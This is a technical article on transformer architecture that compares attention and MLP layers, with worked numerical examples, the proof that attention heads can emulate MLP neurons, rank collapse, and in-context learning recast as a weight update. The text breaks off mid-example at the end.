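# How attention and MLP layers differ, and when a behaviour must be located in one or the other

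## Two kinds of layer, the form they share and the four ways they differ

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models still follow it. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers of two alternating kinds. Attention layers carry information from one position in the sequence to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, often called feed-forward layers, transform the vector at each position separately.

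Researchers who study trained transformers often attribute a behaviour to one kind of layer. For example, they may say that attention copies names and MLPs store facts. This assumes that the two kinds of layer differ, but their formulas are similar, and some rewritings turn one into the other exactly or approximately. How much such an attribution means therefore depends on which differences remain after these rewritings.

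### The residual stream and the attention head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer in terms of its residual stream, the running vector at each position. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, with $d$ coordinates, or channels. Every layer reads $x_i$ through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. The stream does no computing itself. (Real models also have bias terms and a normalisation step before each layer. Elhage and colleagues leave both out, because they mostly fold into the neighbouring weights, and the formulas here do the same.)

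An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head has four weight matrices. From the vector at the position it is writing to, it computes a query; from every position it may read, it computes a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q,\qquad k_j = x_j W_K,\qquad v_j = x_j W_V .$$

It scores each readable position by the dot product of query and key, turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, and writes the weighted sum of the values:

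$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad h_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O .$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the head's queries and keys, often 64 or 128, much shorter than $d$. Softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights at each reading position sum to one. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers work up to September 2026, still gives this as the standard formulation, though it lists several families of alternatives.

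The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. A language model needs the mask because it is trained to predict the next token, and an unmasked head could read that token directly. Every position can read the first one, where many models place a special BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that in these formulas the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ alone determines the score for any pair of vectors, and so where the head reads, while $W_V W_O$ alone determines what it writes once it has read something. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head is a linear map. This split limits the head, because the reading position can influence the result only through the size of the attention weight. Suppose one head in a one-layer model learns to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after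 "keep … at". It does this by attending from the later word back to "keep", and what it then writes depends on "keep" alone. So it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

For example, suppose the stream has two channels and three tokens, $x_1=(2,1)$, $x_2=(0,3)$ and $x_3=(1,0)$. The head's queries and keys both copy the first channel, its values copy the second, and it writes to the second. Since $d_h=1$, dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ has no effect. At position 3 the query is 1 and the keys are 2, 0 and 1, so the scores are also 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing by the total gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The values are 1, 3 and 0, so the head writes $0.67\cdot 1+0.09\cdot 3+0.24\cdot 0=0.94$, and $x_3$ becomes $(1,\,0.94)$. At position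 2 the query is 0, so both visible positions score 0. The head writes the average of their values, 2, and $x_2$ becomes $(0,5)$. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever the score, and $x_1$ becomes $(2,2)$.

### The MLP layer

An MLP layer takes one vector at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

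$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^\top)\,V ,$$

where $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices with $d_m$ rows each and $f$ acts on every number separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of the $d_m$ hidden units is a neuron. Typically $d_m=4d$, which gives the MLP layer $8d^2$ parameters against $4d^2$ for a whole attention layer, so about two-thirds of a typical transformer's layer weights sit in its MLPs.

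In the same example, an MLP layer with two neurons has $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ as the rows of $K$, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as the rows of $V$. At position 3 the products with $(1,0.94)$ are 1.94 and −0.06. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and the layer writes $(1.94,\,0)$. At position 2, where the vector is $(0,5)$, both products are 5 and the layer writes $(5,5)$. At position 1 it writes $(4,0)$. The layer uses the same weights at all three positions, and its computation at one position does not affect its computation at another.

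Most current models use a gated MLP. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the common SwiGLU variant. Each neuron's activation is the product of two dot products of $x$ with learned vectors, one of them first passed through a smooth function similar to ReLU. This product can be negative, but it is still a single number that multiplies the neuron's fixed row of $V$.

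### The shared form

Read the formula for the MLP row by row and it becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{d_m} f(x\cdot k_m)\,v_m ,$$

where $k_m$ and $v_m$ are the $m$-th rows of $K$ and $V$. The layer compares its input with a list of keys and adds up the corresponding values in proportion to the match. A head does this too. The observation is old: Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, credit it to the inventors of the transformer themselves.

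Geva and colleagues compared the MLP formula with that of a "neural memory", $\mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)V$, and correctly concluded that the two differ only in normalisation. The keys and values in their neural memory are weights, as in an MLP, but a self-attention head computes its keys and values from the sequence. A head therefore differs from an MLP more than short quotations of their result suggest.

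Geva and colleagues also tested whether the keys of a trained model match recognisable patterns, since otherwise "key" and "value" would just be new labels. They used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text prefixes that matched it most strongly and had graduate students look for patterns that recurred in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The prefixes often shared a last word in lower layers and more often shared a topic, such as television shows, in upper layers. The results for values were less clear. The researchers converted each value vector into a prediction of the next token and compared the top prediction with the token that actually followed the key's best-matching prefix. The two agreed up to 3.5% of the time in the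 upper layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance, but the agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10. The 25 strongest matches are also little evidence of what a neuron does when it is only moderately active.

Ye and colleagues extended this interpretation to newer models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable features. The two scored in a similar range on eight measures, but some of those measures may be easy to score well on. On one test, which trains simple classifiers on the activations, the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83 and those of a randomly initialised network scored 0.80.

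In *HyperMLP*, Lu and Yang (2026) start from attention and write a head as a two-layer MLP whose weight matrices depend on the context. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the vectors the head can read, then the first weight matrix is $W_QW_K^\top X^\top$, up to the scaling factor, and the second is $XW_VW_O$. Softmax replaces $f$, and the attention scores are the hidden units. The hidden layer is therefore $t$ units wide when the head can read $t$ tokens, whereas an ordinary MLP has a fixed width.

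### What differs

Attention and MLP layers both write $\sum_m c_m v_m$ to position $i$, where the coefficient $c_m$ comes from the match between $x_i$ and a key $k_m$. The coefficients depend on the input in both kinds of layer, not only in attention. In the example, the same two MLP neurons produced 1.94 and 0 at one position and 5 and 5 at another. The two kinds of layer differ in four ways.

A head does token mixing, which combines information from different positions. An MLP layer does channel mixing, which combines different coordinates of the vector at a single position. Attention layers do both, as Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) note in *MLP-Mixer*. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ also recombine channels, but only linearly, while an MLP can respond to a conjunction. For example, once a head has brought "keep" to the position of "in", a neuron at that position can fire for the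 two together and raise the logit for "mind" without raising the logit for "bay".

The two kinds of layer also differ in where their keys and values come from. In an MLP, the keys and values are parameters, so they are the same for every text. In a head, the parameters are only the matrices that produce them. The key for position $j$ is a function of $x_j$, so a different text gives a different list. If $x_1$ in the example had been $(2,11)$, the head would have written 7.6 instead of 0.94 at position 3, with no change to $x_3$ or to any weight.

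The coefficients are also constrained differently. MLP neurons fire independently, so the formula allows all or none of them to be active. Geva and colleagues found between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons active on a typical input. Attention weights must sum to one, so more weight on one position means less on the others, an effect known as softmax competition. If $x_2$ in the example changes from $(0,3)$ to $(2,3)$, the weights at position 3 go from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The weight on the first token drops by more than a third, although neither that token nor the reader has changed. This constraint affects how a head can count and what it does when it has nothing to contribute.

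The last difference is the causal mask, which restricts the positions a head can read. An MLP layer needs no mask because it reads only the position it writes to. Under the mask, later positions can read more positions than earlier ones, so position 1 in the example could read only itself.

### The names bundle separable properties

In an ordinary transformer the four differences always occur together, but other architectures have some without the others. The table sorts four layers by what they mix and by whether the keys and values, or more generally the matrices that do the mixing, are fixed weights or depend on the input.

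| | Fixed after training | Computed from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Token mixing | Token-mixing MLP (MLP-Mixer) | Attention head |
| Channel mixing | Ordinary MLP layer | Attention over channels (XCiT) |

MLP-Mixer is an image classifier without attention. It cuts an image into patches, which serve as its tokens, and arranges them in a table with one row per patch and one column per channel. One MLP processes each row, as in any transformer. Another processes each column, mixing a single channel's values across all patches, and uses the same weights for every channel. The column MLP's keys are therefore lists of positions, fixed in training. Tolstikhin and colleagues report that their largest model, trained on about 300 million images, reached 87.9% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, against 88.6% for a comparable attention-based model. When they trained smaller versions on ImageNet alone,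 the gap was about three points. So token mixing does not need attention, at least for images on a fixed grid.

In *Hydra*, Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) classify token mixers by the matrix that does the mixing. MLP-Mixer falls among those whose matrix does not depend on the data, as does FNet, which uses a fixed Fourier transform. They observe that a dense matrix of fixed weights works only at the sequence length it was made for. To use larger images after training, Tolstikhin and colleagues therefore had to enlarge MLP-Mixer's token-mixing weights, which they did by placing copies of the old ones along the diagonal. An attention head avoids this problem because it computes each entry of its matrix from a pair of tokens, however many there are.

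The bottom right cell is the least familiar. El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *XCiT*, transpose attention so that channels attend to channels. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ now hold the queries, keys and values of all $N$ tokens, one row each. An ordinary head compares rows and gets an $N\times N$ matrix of weights; XCiT compares columns:

$$V\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat K^\top \hat Q/\tau\big),$$

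where the hats mean that every column has length one and $\tau$ is a learned constant. The softmax gives a matrix with one row and one column per channel, and the layer multiplies every token's value vector by this same matrix. The cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than to its square. As channel mixing it is not quite pure. Each entry of $\hat K^\top\hat Q$ is a sum over all tokens, so a change in one patch alters the matrix and through it every other patch. El-Nouby and colleagues describe this communication as only implicit, and add a small convolution after each such layer so that neighbouring patches can exchange information directly.

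The table leaves out softmax and the mask, but both of these differences can be removed as well. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) replaces the ReLU of an MLP layer with softmax, which makes the layer attention over learned keys and values. It then moves those learned pairs into the attention layer, next to the pairs that come from the text. One softmax covers both lists, so the stored pairs and the words in the context share a total weight of one. With as many stored pairs as the MLP had neurons, the parameter count stays the same (ignoring biases), and the paper reports results competitive with ordinary transformers on character-level and word-level language modelling. The new layer computes a different function from the one it replaces, so the result supports the claim that a network can learn to do without separate MLP layers,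 but does not show that an existing network could be converted.

*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) proposes removing softmax from attention, applying ReLU to the scores instead and dividing by the sequence length. In the three-token example, this gives position 3 weights of 0.67, 0 and 0.33. When $x_2$ changes to $(2,3)$, they become 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. The first token keeps its weight because the tokens no longer compete for it. The head still needs some scaling to compute averages. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that with plain ReLU, writing the same sequence twice would double the output.

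How well such heads work seems to depend on sequence length. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several softmax-free variants and finds them about level with softmax at 1,000 tokens. On longer sequences the ReLU versions lose accuracy, and a version with sigmoid (a function that maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1) does much worse at 8,000. Making the sigmoid weights sum to one again brought that version nearly back to softmax's level, which suggests that the fixed sum helps on long inputs. Lu and Yang report that their ReLU-based layers beat softmax attention at equal parameter counts, but those layers also learn an additional mixing across positions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping softmax.

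Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe the mask, which determines the readable positions, as the designer's choice. It allows reading of the preceding tokens in language modelling and the whole sequence in the part of a translation system that reads the source text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also defines a strict mask, under which a position cannot read itself.

### Three senses of location

"This behaviour is in the attention layers" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the others.

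A behaviour must be located in attention if no choice of weights in MLP layers could produce it, and vice versa. Elhage and colleagues' simplest model has no layers and can use only the present token to predict the next one. Adding ordinary MLP layers would not change that, because each receives the vector from one position at a time, so a prediction that uses an earlier word requires attention. An MLP that receives the whole sequence as one input does not have this limit, so a claim that a behaviour requires one kind of layer has to state what input each layer receives.

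When both kinds of layer could produce a behaviour, one may need fewer parameters than the other. Irie and colleagues prove an equivalence that shows how large this difference can be, although it concerns single linear layers and a form of attention without softmax. A linear layer trained by gradient descent on $T$ inputs computes exactly the same function as its initial weights plus attention over $T$ stored pairs, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two, but for a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a million training examples, the weight matrix holds a million numbers and the stored pairs hold two billion.

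The observed location is where interventions show that a particular trained model produces the behaviour. For example, if switching off one head abolishes the behaviour and switching off the MLP layers does not, the behaviour is in that head. Another model, or the same design trained again, might produce it elsewhere. Inspecting weights gives weaker evidence. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy tokens, judging by the eigenvalues of the matrices that link the token a head reads to the predictions it raises. They call this strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can pass the test even if the head lowers the probability of some of the tokens it reads. The model had no MLP layers, so the copying had to be in the attention heads.

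## An MLP neuron rewritten as an attention head

An MLP neuron computes one number from the vector at a position and multiplies a fixed output vector by it. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that a single attention head can do exactly the same if the neuron's activation function is SiLU:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

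SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. A head can compute both factors of $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. Its values are linear in $x$, so they can carry $z$, and softmax over the two scores $0$ and $-z$ gives the weights $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$.

The construction adds one token to the sequence, the bias token, and one coordinate to every vector. The bias token has a 1 in the added coordinate and zeros elsewhere, while text tokens have a 0 there. Take a neuron with key $k_m$ and value $v_m$, and write $W_{QK}$ for $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_{OV}$ for $W_VW_O$. The head that replaces the neuron (Theorem 3 in the paper) has these weight matrices and this mask:

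$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-k_m^\top\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}k_m^\top v_m&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}I&\mathbf 1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ of $\Lambda$ lets position $i$ attend to position $j$. The identity block $I$ lets each text token attend to itself and no other text token, and the column of ones lets every text token attend to the bias token. Both weight matrices have rank one, so the head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query and the value at position $i$ are both $x_i\cdot k_m$. The key is 0 for every text token and −1 for the bias token.

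Suppose $x_i\cdot k_m=2$. The token's attention score is 0 for itself and −2 for the bias token. The exponentials are 1 and 0.135, so the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119. The token's own value is 2 and the bias token's is 0, so the head writes $0.881\cdot 2=1.762$ times $v_m$, which matches SiLU(2). With a pre-activation of −2, the two weights swap and the head writes −0.238 times $v_m$. The softmax doesn't distort the output, because the bias token takes the remaining weight and contributes nothing. Trained heads often put spare weight on a constant token in a similar way.

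Multiplying the matrices by constants gives any function of the form $a_1\mathrm{SiLU}(a_2z)$, which can closely approximate GeLU and ReLU. GeLU differs from $\mathrm{SiLU}(1.702z)/1.702$ by at most 0.0203, at $z=\pm2.27$. ReLU differs from $\mathrm{SiLU}(cz)/c$ by at most $0.2785/c$, so $c=100$ brings the error below 0.003. Only $W_{QK}$ has to grow with $c$, since the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel in $W_{OV}$. Huben and Morris do not test how these errors add up over many neurons and layers.

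The theorem does not cover the gated MLPs used in most current models. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two dot products of $x$, so for large inputs its activation grows with the square of $x$. An attention layer's output grows at most linearly with its input vectors, because the attention weights never exceed one and the values are linear in those vectors. So no sum of heads in one layer can equal a SwiGLU neuron for all inputs.

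### What the conversion costs

Rewriting an MLP layer as attention heads takes one head per neuron. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention heads and 49,152 MLP neurons, so the conversion adds 512 heads for every existing one. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, the number of heads per layer rises from 12 to 3,084.

The conversion need not increase the number of parameters. Huben and Morris point out that the key matrix is the same for every converted head and that the query and value matrices coincide, so each head has to store only two vectors, as the neuron did. The conversion does require more computation. A standard implementation scores every pair of positions and then discards all but two scores in each row, which is wasteful for a function that needs one dot product. Huben and Morris hoped to let researchers apply methods for analysing heads to MLP layers, but they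 say the number of heads is the main obstacle.

### The added coordinate and layer normalisation

To convert a whole transformer, Huben and Morris keep the bias token in the sequence throughout and widen the original heads so that text tokens ignore it. They argue layer by layer that the new residual stream always equals the old one with an unchanged 1 attached. In one doubtful step, they assume that layer normalisation of the widened stream normalises the old coordinates and leaves the new one unchanged.

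Ordinary layer normalisation does not do this. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each one and divides by their standard deviation (Cirrincione, 2026, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*). Before any learned rescaling, the output therefore sums to zero, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues also state. The bias token's vector $(0,\dots,0,1)$ sums to one, so normalisation must change it. With 768 original channels, its last coordinate becomes 27.7 and every other one becomes −0.036. A text token whose coordinates do not average to zero also gets a nonzero value in the added coordinate, and therefore a nonzero key.

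As written, the proof needs a special normalisation that exempts the added coordinate and the bias token. Sukhbaatar and colleagues add learned key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, to attention, and Huben and Morris remark that one such vector could replace the bias token. If the head stores a pair with key −1 and value 0, and $W_K$ is zero so that every text token has key 0, the scores are still $0$ and $-z$. The special normalisation is then unnecessary because the residual stream no longer carries the added coordinate or the bias token. The head still needs a mask that stops each token from attending to other tokens.

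### Skip connections and rank collapse

An attention-only network that matches a full transformer seems to conflict with a negative result from *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021). The paper studies stacks of attention layers without MLPs or skip connections. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output and so create the residual stream. The paper proves that, without them and under certain conditions, the vectors at all positions become identical as depth grows. The matrix of vectors then has rank one, and the output no longer distinguishes between tokens.

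The mechanism is averaging. Each head replaces the vector at a position by a weighted average, which pulls the positions together. Once the vectors are similar, the positions also produce similar attention weights, so the next layer's averages are closer still. Write $\mathrm{res}(X)$ for what remains of $X$ after subtracting the closest matrix whose rows are all the same. With $H$ heads per layer, weights of size at most $\beta$ and $L$ layers, the bound is

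$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^{L})\|\le\Big(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big)^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|^{3^L}.$$

If the bracket equals 1 and the initial residual is 0.5, the residual is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $7\times10^{-9}$ after three. For large weights or large initial differences, the bound does not guarantee collapse, but Dong and colleagues observed it well outside the guaranteed range.

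Adding an MLP after each attention layer changes the bound only by a factor inside the bracket, which is the most the MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs. The MLP slows the collapse but does not rule it out. Skip connections create a path that carries the original vectors past every head to the end. Dong and colleagues prove only that, with skip connections, some weights preserve the residual at any depth, such as value matrices of zero. They leave a general lower bound as an open question. When they removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet, all three collapsed quickly even with their MLPs in place. They caution that the removal also gave the MLPs inputs unlike those in training, so the test may understate what MLPs can do.

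Later work mostly agrees that skip connections help preserve rank. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) found that, on news text and two sets of images, rank survived with skip connections and decayed from the first layers without them. Having them may not be enough, since *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) relates collapse in untrained networks to the strength of the skip connections combined with the scale of the initial weights. In *Force without transmission* (2026), weakening the skip connection drove the collapse in networks of about ten million parameters. Restoring it brought back the rank, but the loss did not return to that of a healthy network. Cirrincione goes furthest, arguing that attention with skip connections almost never loses rank, with or without MLPs. But he measures exact rank, and a matrix can have full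 rank even when its rows are nearly equal, so his result is weaker than the one Dong and colleagues sought.

The converted transformer avoids collapse because it keeps its skip connections, which the original construction needs in order to work. The converted heads write 0 to the added coordinate, so only the skip connection preserves the bias token's 1. Without the skip connection, every score in the next converted layer would be 0. Each token would then split its attention evenly between itself and the bias token, and the head would lose its activation function, writing $z/2$ instead of SiLU$(z)$.

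Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove that masked attention still collapses, but that sparse or local masks slow the collapse. A head that reads only its own position and a constant is as local as a head can be, and it never averages text tokens together. The collapse of pure attention therefore shows only that a transformer can't consist entirely of heads that mix tokens, not that it needs separate MLP layers.

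### Replacing the special mask with large weights

An ordinary causal mask would let the converted heads read every earlier token, but Huben and Morris show that a head can build a stricter mask into its weights (Theorem 9). They append a one-hot encoding of each token's position to the residual stream, which adds 1,024 channels to a model with a 1,024-token context. The new block of $W_{QK}$ is $\Omega\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the stricter mask and $\Omega$ is a large number. This block adds $\Omega$ to the score of every permitted pair, so softmax gives the other pairs almost no weight. The result is approximate, with an error that falls to zero as $\Omega$ grows. The model's own mask must allow every pair that $\Lambda$ allows, so in a causal model the bias token must come first, where every position can read it.

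The required size of $\Omega$ depends on the ordinary scores. If these stay between −10 and 10 and the context has 1,024 tokens, $\Omega=41$ keeps the total weight on forbidden positions below one in a million. Huben and Morris assume a worst case for GPT-2, with very long vectors in the residual stream, and get about 1.6 billion. They use 8 for the size of $W_{QK}$, but their preceding step allows it to be as large as 64, which would give about 13 billion.

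Either number is too large to work in single-precision arithmetic. Near 1.6 billion, neighbouring representable numbers are 128 apart, so scores of $\Omega$ and $\Omega-2$ round to the same value. The two weights become 0.5 each, and the neuron with pre-activation 2 outputs 1 instead of 1.762. Subtracting $\Omega$ from the forbidden scores avoids this. The permitted scores keep their exact values, and the intended weights are unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between scores. But $\Lambda$ has full rank, so the head's queries and keys need roughly as many coordinates as there are positions, where one was enough before. Huben and Morris also expect the huge weights to interfere with regularisation during training.

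With either mask, the construction works by switching off token mixing, so the converted heads carry nothing from one text token to another and do only channel mixing. Theorem 7, a simpler result in the same paper, shows that a head that can read only its own position gives that position a weight of 1 whatever the scores, and so reduces to the linear map $W_{OV}$.

A large enough set of suitably masked attention heads could produce any behaviour that an ungated MLP produces, exactly if the activation function is SiLU and to any desired accuracy if it is ReLU. Such a behaviour therefore never has to be located in an MLP.

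### Why the reverse rewriting fails

The other half comes out differently. Take a transformer and remove every attention layer, leaving the embedding, the MLP layers, the normalisation and the skip connections. Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, $E(t_i)$ its embedding and $p_i$ a vector that encodes the index $i$. The stream begins as

$$x_i^{(0)}=E(t_i)+p_i ,$$

which depends only on $t_i$ and $i$. Each layer then computes

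$$x_i^{(\ell+1)}=x_i^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{FF}_\ell\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{(\ell)})\big).$$

No other position appears on the right-hand side. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ depends only on $t_i$ and $i$, so does $x_i^{(\ell+1)}$, and by induction so does the output at position $i$. This holds for any width, depth and activation function, gated or not.

Suppose the task is to repeat the first word of a two-word text whose second word is always "repeat". A network without attention has to answer at position 2, where the token and the index are the same in every text, so it always gives the same answer. If the first word is equally likely to be any of 1,000 words, the network is right once in 1,000 times at best. A single head that attends from position 2 to position 1 can solve the task.

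Dong and colleagues saw something similar in trained attention networks. They measured how much paths through different numbers of heads contributed on three tasks: memorising labels for sentences, sorting letters and finding which points lie on a convex hull. Paths through one head were clearly useful, but the path that bypassed all the heads carried no useful information. They attributed this to its lack of access to the rest of the sequence.

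Attention heads can imitate an MLP by not mixing tokens, but no choice of weights lets an MLP applied to one position at a time mix them. Any behaviour whose output at one position must change with another token therefore requires a token-mixing layer.

The proof does not identify which head, which layer or how many heads are involved. It also does not show that the head does more than copy an earlier token unchanged to the current position, where an MLP could then do all the computing.

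Layers other than attention can also mix tokens. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) replaces self-attention with gMLP, a gated MLP that mixes positions, and reports results competitive with transformers at predicting masked words and classifying images. On tasks that require aligning two sentences, gMLP had to be substantially larger to match transformers, but a gMLP with a small attention head did better still without the extra size. The proof also assumes that the MLP receives one position at a time. When *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) joined the embeddings of two input tokens into one vector, an MLP without attention did as well as a transformer.

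### Layers that do both jobs

Huben and Morris prove that attention heads can replace MLPs, but they do not prove that a network trained this way would perform well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested a related idea in 2019 by training attention-only networks with 1,024 or 2,048 persistent vectors per head.

The table compares these networks with the strongest transformer the paper lists in the same size class. Bits per character and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

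| Test | Merged layers | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small (bits per character) | 1.01 (39M parameters) | 1.02 (39M) |
| enwik8, large | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8, small | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
| text8, large | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103, small (perplexity) | 20.6 (133M) | 24.0 (151M) |

These results were strong for 2019 but are now dated. The enwik8 and text8 comparisons are fairer because both networks learn how far back each head can attend. The WikiText-103 transformer in the table lacked this feature, so the 3.4-point gain is not due to the merged layers alone. A larger transformer, with 257 million parameters, did better than both, at 18.3.

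Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested variants of the design on text8. The network did poorly without persistent vectors, which makes it a transformer with no MLPs. Using separate softmaxes for the stored pairs and the text was worse than using one shared softmax, and reserving half of the heads for each did not work well. Keeping the MLP as a separate layer and replacing its ReLU with softmax was also worse than merging it into attention. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the stored pairs and the text compete for attention weight, which doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer.

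Later work used the idea but did not make separate MLPs obsolete. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, treat the MLP as a memory of key-value pairs and enlarge it, but keep it as a separate layer. *TokenFormer* (2024) goes further than the 2019 design by replacing every linear projection in the transformer with attention to learned parameter vectors. Its main advantage is that a designer can enlarge a trained model by adding more of these vectors instead of training a new one from scratch.

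Yang, Wang and Li (2025), in *UMoE*, approach the merger from the attention side. They regroup the formula for an attention layer so that averaging comes first:

$$\sum_{h}\,(a_hX)\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h} ,$$

where $a_h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ at the reading position. After the averaging come two weight matrices in a row, which is a two-layer MLP without an activation function. Yang and colleagues insert the activation function and use the resulting small MLPs as "experts", of which the model selects a few for each token. The same experts serve in the attention layer, where they read an average of tokens, and in the MLP layer, where they read one token. An MLP layer is then the special case in which each token attends only to itself, as in Huben and Morris's construction.

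In the smaller models, with about 540 million parameters, the shared experts reached a perplexity of 20.44 on web text, compared with 20.80 for a conventional expert model given the same computation. In models with nearly four billion parameters, the gap was narrower, at 15.95 compared with 16.09.

Yang and colleagues also moved experts from the MLP layers to the attention layers while keeping 20 active in total. Perplexity was 22.82 with 4 in attention and 16 in the MLP layers, 22.44 with 12 in attention, 22.50 with 16, and best, at 21.75, with all 20. They take this as evidence that an MLP is a less expressive special case of attention. However, each expert in an attention layer does its own averaging over the text, so the best configuration also did the most computation. Its attention layers also contain the nonlinear step of an MLP. Removing the activation function from the experts in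 the standard configuration raised perplexity from 22.82 to 24.43. They leave a design with one unified layer to future work.

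## A prompt rewritten as a change to MLP weights

The proof that MLP layers cannot mix tokens assumes that their weights stay the same from one text to the next. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) considers weights that may depend on the text. It proves that a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP layer) gives the same output with a prompt as it would give without the prompt after a specific change to its MLP weights. The paper is about in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The equivalence does not by itself show that in-context learning happens in the MLP layers.

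### The smallest change that replaces a context

For a given token, let the context be the text before it. Let $a$ be the vector that the attention layer passes to the MLP without the context, $a_C$ the vector it passes with the context, and $\delta=a_C-a$ the difference. The MLP's first weight matrix $W$ is the matrix $K$ from the earlier formula, with one neuron's key $k_m$ in each row, but here it multiplies column vectors from the left. We ignore skip connections for now.

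With the context, the first step of the MLP gives $Wa_C$. To get the same result from $a$, add a matrix $M$ to the weights such that

$$(W+M)\,a=Wa_C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad Ma=W\delta .$$

The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers and gives the same output.

Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. They find it with Lagrange multipliers, but it is enough to look at one row at a time. Row $m$ of $M$ must have the dot product $k_m\cdot\delta$ with $a$, and the shortest vector with a given dot product with $a$ points along $a$. So the row is $(k_m\cdot\delta)\,a^\top/\|a\|^2$, and all the rows together give

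$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Every row of the change is a multiple of $a$, so the change has rank one. Adding each row to its neuron's key changes the neuron's match by as much as the context would have.

The formula works only if $a\neq0$. If $a$ is zero, then $Ma$ is zero for every $M$, and no change to $W$ can reproduce the effect of the context. If $a$ is small, the entries of $\Delta W$ become large. The theorem also covers removing only part of the context. In that case, $a$ is the attention output with the remaining text and must again be non-zero.

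For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference $\delta$ is $(0,1)$ and $W\delta$ is $(2,1)$. Since $a$ has length one, the change is

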